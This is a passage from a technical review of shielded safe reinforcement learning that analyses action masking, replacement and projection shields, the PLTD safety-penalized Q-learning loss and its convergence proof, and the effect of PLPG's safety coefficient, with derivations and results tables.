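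| Executed action | −0.07 (1%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.44 (68%) |
| Both | −0.07 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.35 (16%) | −0.36 (41%) | −0.39 (57%) |

Here replacement means random replacement. The learners differed as the theory predicts. DQN, TD3 and SAC each performed about equally well with all four recordings. PPO did badly whenever it learned from the executed action alone, and the shield then had to change between 68% and 86% of its actions. On the pendulum, PPO with projection and the executed action scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones, while nearly every other combination scored between about −0.06 and −0.15.

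Krasowski and colleagues recommend learning from the executed action only with off-policy methods, and these numbers support that. They also conclude from training curves averaged over all five algorithms that using the executed action helps with projection and hurts with replacement, but averaging hides the differences between algorithms. After training, the average reward with projection is −0.24 for the proposed action and −0.27 for the executed one, because PPO's drop in reward outweighs small gains for the other three algorithms.

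The finding that a penalty helps holds only in part. For DQN, the penalty improved projection but made no real difference to random replacement, which needed almost no interventions. For discrete PPO, it helped with every kind of substitute action, raising the reward with a failsafe action from −0.34 to −0.19. For continuous PPO, it helped with random replacement, but the rewards with projection and with a failsafe action fell slightly.

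Under projection, the penalty nearly eliminated interventions for the two learners with discrete actions but barely reduced them for the continuous ones. The intervention rate went from 47% to 44% for continuous PPO and from 52% to 49% for SAC, and stayed at 26% for TD3. This is plausibly because the penalty was constant. If nearly all of a policy's proposed actions are beyond the limit, they receive the same penalty, which therefore doesn't steer the agent toward smaller actions. A penalty that grows with the distance past the limit might work better, but the benchmark didn't include one.

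### Masking continuous actions

When actions are continuous, masking can't delete unsafe ones from a list, so Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the whole action range to fit the safe range. If a car can accelerate between −3 and 3 m/s² and only −1 to 1 is safe, the mask divides every action by 3, so a choice of 3 becomes 1 and a choice of 1.5 becomes 0.5. Their version works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre.

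The mask changes safe choices as well as unsafe ones (0.6 becomes 0.2), so the question of what to record returns at every step. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, answer it for PPO and extend masking to other convex shapes. They propose three masks:

- The ray mask moves each action towards the centre of the allowed set along a straight line. If the allowed set ends at distance 1 in some direction and the full action space ends at 3, the mask divides distances in that direction by 3.
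- The generator mask lets the network choose a point in a cube, which a linear map turns into an allowed action. The cube can have more dimensions than the action space.
- The distributional mask cuts off the policy's probability density outside the allowed set and rescales the rest. This is the direct counterpart of masking a discrete list.

For the ray mask, the probability density of the executed action equals the density of the original choice times a factor that depends on the geometry of the two sets. The network's parameters don't affect this factor, so it disappears from the gradient of the log-probability:

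$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(\tilde a|s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The factor also cancels in PPO's ratio, so PPO can record the original choice and treat the ray mask as part of the environment without error. The distributional mask is harder because its gradient includes the total probability of the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues treat that total as a constant, which brings back the mismatch between $\log \pi$ and $\log \pi^+$. They suggest this may explain why the distributional mask converged slightly worse.

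The masks were tested with PPO on four tasks, with ten seeds each. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal on the other side of an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilizing a drone, in two or three dimensions. The last is Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, where the rule limits the total power of the joints instead of enforcing safety. The table gives the average return after training and the approximate share of the action space that the masks allowed.

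| | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| PPO alone | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 234.9 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,941.8 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,443.6 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Masking clearly beat replacement on Seeker and Walker2D, and the methods were about equal on the drones. PPO alone did badly on Walker2D because breaking the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, it scored 2,177.6, but only 0.05% of its actions would have respected it. Stolz and colleagues didn't test the distributional mask on Walker2D because training would have taken about 60 hours, compared with about one hour or less for the other methods.

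### Why the two comparisons disagree

From the results on Seeker and the drones, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the share of allowed actions isn't too small. Walker2D doesn't fit, since it has the smallest share but the largest advantage for masking.

A better explanation for Walker2D is that random replacement gives all forbidden choices in a state the same expected outcome. About 92% of the action space therefore looks identical to the agent, and it learns little from varying its choice there. Under the ray mask, each choice leads to a different allowed action. This can't be the whole explanation, because masking should then also have an advantage on the drones, where roughly three quarters of the actions are forbidden.

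On Seeker, the results also depended on how Stolz and colleagues tested the trained agents. The replacement agent often reached the goal during training, but it failed in all ten test runs they show. In testing, the policy always proposed its most likely action instead of sampling. The agent had probably come to rely on randomness, in its own sampling or in the shield's substitutes, to get around the obstacle.

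The masks also differ. Stolz and colleagues found that boxes often couldn't represent the allowed actions on their version of the 2D drone, where the agent controls two thrusts that jointly determine height and rotation. Krasowski and colleagues' drone has separate controls for thrust and angle, but boxes may still have excluded useful actions. That might explain why masking did poorly with continuous PPO, but not why it did worse than replacement with DQN and discrete PPO, where the mask removed individual actions from a list.

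Tuning could also explain some of the difference. Stolz and colleagues tuned each method on each task with a 50-trial search. Krasowski and colleagues list one group of settings per algorithm and task, shared by all the shields. A mask that divides actions by 3 also divides the exploration noise by 3, so settings that work well for replacement may work badly for masking.

None of these masks applies directly when the allowed actions form several separate pieces, as when a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Grams studied this case with PPO, TD3 and DQN. When the restrictions were present during training, the best method was projection, masking or a version of TD3 that rescales actions to fit each interval, depending on the task. Replacement, which performed best in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, wasn't among the leading methods.

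## Can a safety penalty be added to the Q-learning loss?

PLTD adds a safety term to the Q-learner's squared-error loss, and this term gets smaller as the agent's policy gets safer. Masking, replacement and intervention penalties leave the form of the loss unchanged. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024), the first version of the paper that introduced PLTD, presents it as the Q-learning counterpart of PLPG. Chatterji and Acar published a revised version, which includes a convergence proof, at the ECAI conference in 2025.

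In PLPG, safety information reaches the network through the shielded policy gradient and a separate safety term. A Q-learner has no policy gradient, so Chatterji and Acar keep only the safety term.

### The PLTD loss

PLTD minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(r_t + \gamma X - Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 - \alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s_t)\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

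- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of steps $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$ drawn from the replay buffer, where $a_t$ is the executed action.
- $Q_\theta$ is the network that estimates action values, with parameters $\theta$.
- $X$ is the estimated value of the next state. In the off-policy form, $X = \max_b Q_\theta(s_{t+1},b)$, as in Q-learning. In the on-policy form, $X = Q_\theta(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, as in SARSA.
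- $P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi^+(a|s)$ is the probability that an action from the shielded policy is safe.
- $\alpha \ge 0$ is the safety coefficient.

If the shielded policy is certain to be safe, the logarithm is 0 and the loss is unchanged. If it is safe with probability 0.833, the safety term adds 0.18 to the loss for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.91 for $\alpha = 5$. The shield still changes which actions the agent chooses, so it affects both how a PLTD agent acts and how it trains.

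Chatterji and Acar offer two forms because of the coverage condition, which Yang and colleagues raised for off-policy learning with a shield. But the on-policy form is only approximately on-policy, since the next action comes from a buffer. In CartSafe, the cart-balancing task on which Chatterji and Acar tested PLTD, the buffer holds 10,000 steps and an episode lasts at most 200. A full buffer therefore covers at least 50 episodes, and the agent can learn from a next action stored that long ago.

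A Q-network's outputs are predictions of the return, so if the safety term moves them, they become inaccurate. The same term doesn't cause this problem in PPO, because PPO's logits only determine the action probabilities and aren't predictions of anything.

### How the penalty reaches the Q-values

The safety term depends on $Q_\theta$ indirectly. The Q-values determine the base policy $\pi$, the shield turns $\pi$ into $\pi^+$, and $\pi^+$ determines the probability of safety. The gradient has to pass back through all of these steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out that programs in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language in which these shields are written, are differentiable, so a shielded policy can be used in any policy-gradient method. The gradient can therefore pass through the shield. In a Q-learner, it also has to pass from the base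 policy to the Q-values, and whether this is possible depends on how the agent explores.

Chatterji and Acar don't derive the gradient, but with softmax choice the calculation is short. The shielded policy is proportional to $P(\text{safe}|s,a)\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, so raising $Q(s,b)$ changes the probability of action $a$ at the rate $\pi^+(a|s)\,(\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi^+(b|s))/\tau$. Multiplying by each action's safety, adding up and dividing by the total gives

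$$\frac{\partial \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)}{\partial Q(s,b)} = \frac{\pi^+(b|s)}{\tau}\left(\frac{P(\text{safe}|s,b)}{P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)} - 1\right)$$

The derivative is positive for actions that are safer than the shielded policy's average and negative for the others, and the derivatives in a state add up to zero.

Suppose a state has two actions, one safe with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.5. This matches the CartSafe shield when the cart has just entered the forbidden outer part of the track. Moving back towards the centre is safe with probability 1, and moving further out is safe with probability 0.5. With equal Q-values and a temperature of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

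| | Safer action | Riskier action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Base policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shielded policy | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Derivative of log-safety | +0.133 | −0.133 |

The shielded policy is safe with probability $0.667 + 0.333 \times 0.5 = 0.833$. If the Q-values are stored in a table, each gradient step on the penalty raises the safer action's estimate by $0.133\,\alpha$ times the learning rate and lowers the riskier action's by the same amount. The penalty changes both estimates whichever action the agent took, whereas the squared error changes only the estimate for the action taken.

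### Why the gradient disappears with ε-greedy choice

An ε-greedy policy uses the Q-values only to identify the action with the highest value. A small change in the Q-values therefore leaves the policy unchanged, so the derivative of the safety term is zero except at an exact tie for the highest value, where it doesn't exist.

The penalty still depends on which action has the higher estimated value. In the two-action state with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shielded policy is safe with probability 0.548 if the riskier action has the higher estimate, and 0.987 if the safer one does. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty drops from 0.60 to 0.01 when the safer action's estimate overtakes the riskier one's. Gradient descent can't use this drop because the penalty is constant on both sides of it.

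So if the shield receives the ε-greedy probabilities, PLTD trains exactly like DQN with a shield on its action choice, and $\alpha$ has no effect. Chatterji and Acar ran ε-greedy agents on CartSafe with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$. In that case, both agents would use the same algorithm, and any difference between their results would be due to chance.

Chatterji and Acar don't say clearly which probabilities the shield receives. They define its input as the agent's action distribution, and in another experiment they describe an ε-greedy agent with $\varepsilon$ close to 1 as having a uniform distribution, which suggests that the shield receives the ε-greedy probabilities. But they also write that the agent samples from the shielded policy with "some exploration or exploitation method", which could mean that the shield receives a softmax of the Q-values and the ε-greedy choice comes afterwards.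 The penalty would then have a gradient, but a uniformly random exploratory action would bypass the shield. Their code on GitHub could settle the question. If the shield does receive the ε-greedy probabilities, that would help explain why it had so little effect on the safety of their ε-greedy agents in CartSafe.

### How far the penalty moves the estimates

With softmax choice, the penalty does have a gradient, and it pulls the estimates away from the true expected returns until the squared error pulls back equally hard. To find the balance in a table of values, let $\bar y(s,b)$ be the average update target for action $b$ in state $s$, and let $d(b)$ be the share of training samples from $s$ in which the agent took $b$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

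$$Q(s,b) = \bar y(s,b) + \frac{\alpha}{2\,d(b)}\,\frac{\partial \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)}{\partial Q(s,b)}$$

If the data come from the current shielded policy, then $d(b) = \pi^+(b|s)$, which cancels against the same factor in the derivative:

$$Q(s,b) = \bar y(s,b) + \frac{\alpha}{2\tau}\left(\frac{P(\text{safe}|s,b)}{P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)} - 1\right)$$

The penalty biases the estimates even with unlimited data. Without it, the correction would be zero and the estimate would equal the average target. The bias lowers an estimate by at most $\alpha/(2\tau)$ if the data match the current policy. Older data can break this limit. If an action has become common in the policy but is rare in the buffer, the squared-error term gives it little weight, so the penalty can lower its estimate further.

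The next table applies these formulas to the two-action state, assuming both actions have the same true return. The probability of safety on the right-hand side depends on the Q-values, so the numbers come from solving the equations for both actions together.

| $\alpha$ | Training data | Bias, safer action | Bias, riskier action | Probability of the riskier action under the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
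| 0 | either | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | both actions equally often | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1 | from the shielded policy | +0.08 | −0.21 | 0.27 |
| 5 | both actions equally often | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0.18 |
| 5 | from the shielded policy | +0.16 | −1.17 | 0.12 |

The penalty makes the agent safer. The shield alone lowers the chance of an unsafe action from 25% to 17%, and with data from the shielded policy, the penalty lowers it further to about 14% for $\alpha = 1$ and 6% for $\alpha = 5$. But the penalty also makes the two estimates differ by 0.29 for $\alpha = 1$ and 1.33 for $\alpha = 5$, when they should be equal. For comparison, CartSafe gives a reward of 1 or −1 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$, so no return can exceed 10, and a single push to the left or right probably changes the return by much less than 10.

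A designer who is willing to give up some reward for safety wants the riskier action to look worse, so the bias is arguably desirable if all that matters is which action the agent picks in this state. The bias causes a problem, though, because a Q-learner also uses its estimates in the update targets of other states.

### What happens in earlier states

Suppose that in an earlier state, "stop" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "go" gives 0 and leads to the two-action state. Both actions are certain to be safe, so the penalty in the earlier state is zero. Either action in the two-action state gives a return of 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, "go" is worth 0.9. The agent should stop, because "stop" is worth more and avoids the risk in the two-action state.

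With $\alpha = 5$ and data from the shielded policy, the safer action's estimate is 1.16 instead of 1. The off-policy target for "go" takes the maximum, so it is $0.9 \times 1.16 \approx 1.04$. The safety penalty has therefore led the agent to rate "go", the more dangerous route, above "stop".

The penalty raises the maximum Q-value in a state when the action with the highest estimate is safer than the policy's average. If that action is riskier than average, the penalty lowers the maximum, and the estimates at earlier states become too low for actions that lead there.

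The on-policy form doesn't have this problem if the next action comes from the current shielded policy. The biases in a state cancel exactly when weighted by that policy's action probabilities. In the example, $0.883 \times 0.155$ and $0.117 \times 1.172$ are both about 0.137, so the average next value is 1, the target for "go" averages 0.9, and the agent prefers to stop. Chatterji and Acar don't mention this advantage. With a large replay buffer, the cancellation is only approximate because some next actions come from older policies.

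Even if the targets are unbiased, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid a dangerous state. Its gradient depends on how much safer some actions in a state are than others. If every action in a state is safe with probability 0.28, the penalty is large (1.27 for $\alpha = 1$), but its gradient is zero because no change in the Q-values would make the policy safer there. The penalty isn't part of the reward or the update target either, so it doesn't lower the Q-values of actions that lead to this state.

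A shield that looks further ahead would help, because it could mark the earlier action as risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* notes that probabilistic logic shields normally judge only the next action. They can look several steps ahead if the logic program includes future transitions, but these can be cumbersome to specify, and the computation needed to calculate the probabilities rises sharply.

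An alternative is to subtract a risk penalty from the reward, for example $c\,(1 - P(\text{safe}|s,a))$ with weight $c$. The Q-values are then the true expected returns under the modified reward, and the update targets carry the penalty back to earlier states. With $c = 1$, the two actions in the example are worth 1 and 0.5, the target for "go" is 0.9, and the agent stops. If every action in a state is risky, the state's value falls. This also works with ε-greedy action selection, because no gradient has to pass through the policy. The designer still has to choose $c$, and a poor choice can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

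### The convergence proposition

Chatterji and Acar prove that PLTD converges when the environment is a finite MDP with $\gamma < 1$, the agent stores its values in a table, and the learning rates satisfy the standard step-size conditions. They also assume that the agent never takes an unsafe action, takes every safe action infinitely often, and gradually becomes greedy. The most important condition is that the shield has perfect sensor information, meaning that every fact it receives about the state is either certainly true or certainly false.

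The proof has three main steps:

1. With such sensors and rules of the form "it is unsafe to take action $a$ when hazard $h$ is present", each action is safe with probability 0 or 1.
2. The shielded policy then takes only safe actions, so $P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s) = 1$. Its logarithm is 0, and only the squared error is left in the loss.
3. The classical convergence proofs for Q-learning and SARSA therefore apply to the safe actions, and the estimates converge to the values of the best safe policy.

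The second step removes the penalty, which leaves the convergence theorem for ordinary Q-learning over the safe actions. The theorem would hold for any value of $\alpha$, but it doesn't cover the case where the penalty is active.

The proposition also covers fewer cases than the phrase "perfect sensor information" suggests. It does not cover CartSafe, where the shield receives the cart's exact position but uses the distance from the centre as a probability of danger, so an action can be safe with probability 0.5. It also does not cover Yang and colleagues' car example, where accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating would have a 0.1 chance of being safe even if the obstacle were detected with certainty.

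The proof and the loss also differ in which actions they take the maximum over. In the third step of the proof, Chatterji and Acar take it over safe actions only, which they describe as a minor change of notation. But the printed loss takes it over all actions, which makes it a different algorithm, with the same weakness as the unmasked target described earlier.

The proposition therefore holds for a version of PLTD with a masked target, but it holds for the printed off-policy loss only if the initial value estimates of the blocked actions are low enough. Masking the target is simple when the shield has perfect information, because the shield already identifies which actions to leave out of the maximum. It is less obvious how to mask the target with a probabilistic shield. If an action is safe with probability 0.01, the agent will hardly ever take it, but it isn't blocked, so its estimate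 still counts fully in the maximum.

The on-policy form avoids this gap because the next action in its target is a safe one that the agent took. But it depends more on the requirement that the agent gradually become greedy, since SARSA's estimates include the effects of exploration. Chatterji and Acar suggest meeting this requirement by applying the mask first and then choosing ε-greedily among the safe actions. An agent that passes its ordinary ε-greedy probabilities through the shield may not meet it, because whenever a blocked action has the highest estimate, the agent chooses uniformly among the safe actions, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. A softmax agent with a fixed temperature, like the ones in their experiments, doesn't become greedy either.

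Chatterji and Acar ran PLTD in two environments, CartSafe and the Centipede game, and both leave the same question open. In the Centipede game, two players repeatedly decide whether to continue, so that a shared pot grows, or to stop and take a slightly larger share. The shield always marks stopping as unsafe, so all the shielded Q-learners cooperated from the start because "continue" was the only action allowed. The shielded policy was therefore safe by the shield's definition, and the penalty and its gradient were zero. This experiment shows that the shield works on the action choice but does not test the penalty in the loss, so CartSafe is their only test of an active penalty.

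Chatterji and Acar claim no convergence result for neural networks. They write that global convergence is unknown for deep Q-networks and recommend the usual stabilizing devices, such as a replay buffer and a target network. They claim convergence for linear function approximation, citing a theorem by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. But that theorem covers estimating the value of a fixed policy from its own data. It doesn't cover the off-policy form of PLTD, which takes a maximum over actions and learns from old data, so the deadly triad remains a risk.

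## How much does the size of the safety coefficient matter?

PLPG, the shielded version of PPO, also has a safety coefficient α, and Yang and colleagues trained agents with five values of it. A small α reduced violations in four of six task versions and, on average, lowered the reward only slightly. The largest value, 5, lowered the reward in all six and increased violations in five. In Pacman, no value of α made the agent safer.

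### The safety loss and its sign

A probabilistic shield lets some unsafe actions through. If one of them happens to bring a high reward, the shielded policy gradient makes it more likely. To counteract this, PLPG adds a safety loss, the same term that PLTD later borrowed:

$$L^s(s) = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)$$

The loss grows without limit as the probability of safety approaches 0. The idea comes from semantic loss, a method for training neural networks to satisfy logical rules.

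To raise the return and lower the safety loss together, training should move the network's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t|s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s_t)\right]$$

Yang and colleagues' 2023 preprint and the version published at the IJCAI conference that year both have a minus sign in front of α. With the minus sign, a step up the gradient raises the return but makes the policy less safe, and a step down does the reverse. The minus sign belongs to the gradient of the loss, which training should descend, but the rest of the formula is a gradient of the return, which training should ascend. The experiments presumably used the right sign, because violations fell sharply in four of the six task versions at $\alpha = 0.1$. PLTD's printed loss doesn't have this problem, since training minimizes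 both of its terms.

### How strongly a given α pushes

For a softmax policy with exact advantages, the two terms combine into a simple expression. The average gradient for the logit of action $b$ is

$$\pi^+(b|s)\left[A(s,b) + \alpha\left(\frac{P(\text{safe}|s,b)}{P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)} - 1\right)\right]$$

So the safety term, which has the same form as in PLTD, acts like a correction to each action's advantage.

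In the simplified car example, where accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, the shielded policy is safe with probability 0.84, so the safety loss is 0.17. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction is −0.67 for accelerating and +0.19 for each other action. The advantage of accelerating must therefore exceed that of the other actions by about 0.85 before training favours it. The required gap is 0.085 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4.3 with $\alpha = 5$.

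Whether 4.3 is large depends on the scale of the advantages. PPO implementations commonly rescale the advantages in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1. In that case, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 affects the choice only between actions that are nearly equally good, while an $\alpha$ of 5 outweighs almost any difference in reward. Without rescaling, a designer who multiplies all the rewards by 10 must also multiply $\alpha$ by 10 to keep the same balance.

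A large α can also make training unstable. PPO limits its step size by clipping the probability ratio, but the safety loss doesn't contain that ratio. If a program adds the loss to PPO's objective, the safety term keeps changing the policy through all 60 gradient steps on a batch, even after clipping has stopped the reward term from changing it.

As in PLTD, the safety term compares actions within a state and doesn't carry risk back to earlier states. PPO's critic learns only from rewards, so even a large α gives the agent no reason to avoid states where every action is dangerous.

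### The results for five values of α

The first table shows the violations for PLPG with noisy sensors, on the same scale as before. Each number is an average over five seeds, and the last row averages the six task versions.

| Violations | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Stars 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
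| Pacman 1 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The second table shows the return of the same agents.

| Return | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
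| Stars 2 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0.1 and 1, where violations are lowest and the return is best. For violations, this holds in Stars and Car Racing but not in Pacman. Setting $\alpha = 0$, which removes the safety term, gave the fewest violations in both versions of Pacman. In Pacman 1, it also gave the highest return of the values tried.

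The range of the safety coefficient α is too wide if the goal is a high return. The best return was always at α = 0 or 0.1, and the average return fell from 0.74 at α = 0.1 to 0.60 at α = 1 without any gain in safety. Using α = 0.1 for every task would have given a higher return than Yang and colleagues got by tuning α for each task (0.74 against 0.68), with nearly as few violations (0.35 against 0.33).

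In Stars 1, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cut violations from about 4,350 to about 150 over the 600,000 training steps, but it also cut the return by more than a quarter, a large drop that isn't visible in the averages. A smaller α might have kept more of the reward, but there are no results between 0 and 0.1. There are also none between 1 and 5, so it isn't clear where the harm begins.

Yang and colleagues selected α by comparing violations over only five seeds per value, so the results for the chosen values are probably partly due to luck. In Pacman they departed from this rule, picking 0.5 and 0.1 although 0 scored 0.01 lower on the violation scale. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the reported Pacman agents therefore include a safety term that had no measurable benefit. Chatterji and Acar also found no significant difference between values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for shielded PPO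 in CartSafe.

### Why a large α can increase violations

In Stars 1, the agent had about 7,500 violations with $\alpha = 5$, more than with no safety term at all. Too much caution alone can't explain this. The fires don't move, so an overly cautious agent would stand still, earning little but staying safe. Training must therefore have failed to find even the safe behaviour that the loss rewards. The unclipped steps described above are a plausible cause, but Yang and colleagues don't investigate this.

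Pacman has a different problem. The shield's program checks two steps ahead. In this program, a ghost may move to any neighbouring cell or stay where it is at each step, while the agent moves once and then waits. If a ghost is in the cell directly above the agent, it could reach the agent's cell or any of the four cells next to it within two steps, so the shield marks all five actions as unsafe.

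With noisy sensors, the five actions then have nearly the same small probability of being safe. That probability cancels in the shield's formula, so the shielded policy is almost the same as the base policy. The safety loss is large but has almost no gradient, because no change of action would lower it. Multiplying it by a larger α doesn't help. (With perfect sensors, all five probabilities are exactly 0 and the formula is undefined, so the program needs some fallback.)

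The safety term can still have an effect when the ghost is two cells away, because retreating counts as safe at that distance. But the shield already favours retreating, so a larger α adds little. The agent would need a reason to keep its distance from ghosts much earlier, and this loss can't provide one.

### Removing one gradient at a time

Yang and colleagues also compared PLPG with two reduced versions, one with only the safety gradient and one with only the shielded policy gradient (the same as $\alpha = 0$). The first table below gives the violations and the second gives the return, both with perfect and noisy sensors.

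| Violations | Safety only, perfect | Policy only, perfect | Both, perfect | Safety only, noisy | Policy only, noisy | Both, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
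| Car Racing 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

| Return | Safety only, perfect | Policy only, perfect | Both, perfect | Safety only, noisy | Policy only, noisy | Both, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Stars 2 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
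| Car Racing 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The name "safety only" is misleading. The agent was most likely ordinary PPO with the safety loss added and no shield on its actions. An agent trained only on the safety loss would have no information about rewards, but this one had the highest return in the table in Car Racing 1. With perfect sensors, a working shield prevents every violation in Stars 1, but this agent scored 0.52, so it can't have had one. Its returns with perfect sensors were also close to those of plain PPO on four of the six task versions.

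On that reading, the comparison separates the effect of the shield from that of the loss. Adding the loss to plain PPO with perfect sensors cut violations from 0.90 to 0.52 in Stars 1 and from 0.60 to 0.14 in Car Racing 1, but only from 0.92 to 0.89 in Pacman 1. The shield alone did better than the loss alone in Stars and Pacman, but worse in Car Racing. Yang and colleagues again attribute the Car Racing result to the car's inertia.

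Using both the shield and the loss gave the fewest violations on average, 0.34 with perfect sensors and 0.33 with noisy ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the shield alone. It also lowered the average return, from 0.73 to 0.64 with perfect sensors and from 0.75 to 0.68 with noisy ones. In Car Racing 1 with perfect sensors, the agent with only the loss had fewer violations and a higher return than the agent with both.

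### A loss that should have no effect

With perfect sensors, adding the safety loss in Car Racing 1 cut violations from 0.58 to 0.21. This is puzzling because, under a hard shield, $P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s) = 1$ whenever at least one action is safe, so the loss stays at 0 and has no gradient at any α.

A lack of safe actions can't be the explanation in Car Racing. The shield's program forbids accelerating, or steering towards the grass, when there is grass on exactly one side of the car, but it always allows braking and doing nothing. With perfect sensors, the printed loss is therefore exactly zero in every state.

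Chatterji and Acar's work contains the same tension. Their convergence proof relies on the penalty vanishing when safety is certain, yet they write elsewhere that agents under a deterministic shield "still receive gradient-based learning signals". They are describing a game in which five players decide whether to pay money into a pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally. The shield forces some players to contribute. For those players, $\pi^+$ gives contributing a probability of 1 whatever the network outputs, so the gradient of $\log \pi^+$ is also zero. By the printed formulas, the policy network therefore learns nothing from their moves.

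They report that it does learn something. With the same number of shielded players, overall cooperation is at least as high when all five players share one policy network and one critic as when they share only the critic or nothing. It is also highest in the setting where contributing usually loses money. This is hard to explain unless the base policy's probabilities enter the training somewhere.

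### Does the loss use the base policy?

Both puzzles disappear if the programs compute the loss from the base policy, as $-\log P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$. A hard shield doesn't make the base policy safe, so this loss still has a gradient. The next table compares the two versions of the loss for the car when the base policy accelerates with probability 0.5 and the other four actions are certain to be safe. The "push" is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of accelerating, with $\alpha = 1$.

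| Probability that accelerating is safe | Loss from $\pi^+$ | Push from $\pi^+$ | Loss from $\pi$ | Push from $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.45 | −0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 |

As the shield becomes more certain that accelerating is unsafe, the loss from $\pi^+$ shrinks and the loss from $\pi$ grows. When the probability that accelerating is safe is 0.02, the push from $\pi$ is 25 times as strong as the push from $\pi^+$. This difference also matters for the noisy-sensor results, because those sensors were over 99% accurate and probably gave values close to 0 or 1 most of the time. It is surprising that $\alpha = 0.1$ could halve violations in Car Racing with the printed loss, but much less surprising with the loss from the base policy.

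For a hard shield, the loss from $\pi$ adds the same push that the mismatched gradient adds by accident, but with a fixed positive weight. Because the network shares parameters across states, this push can also change what the agent does in similar states where the shield doesn't act. For example, a car that learns not to propose accelerating beside the grass may also accelerate less on the approach, and so slide less.

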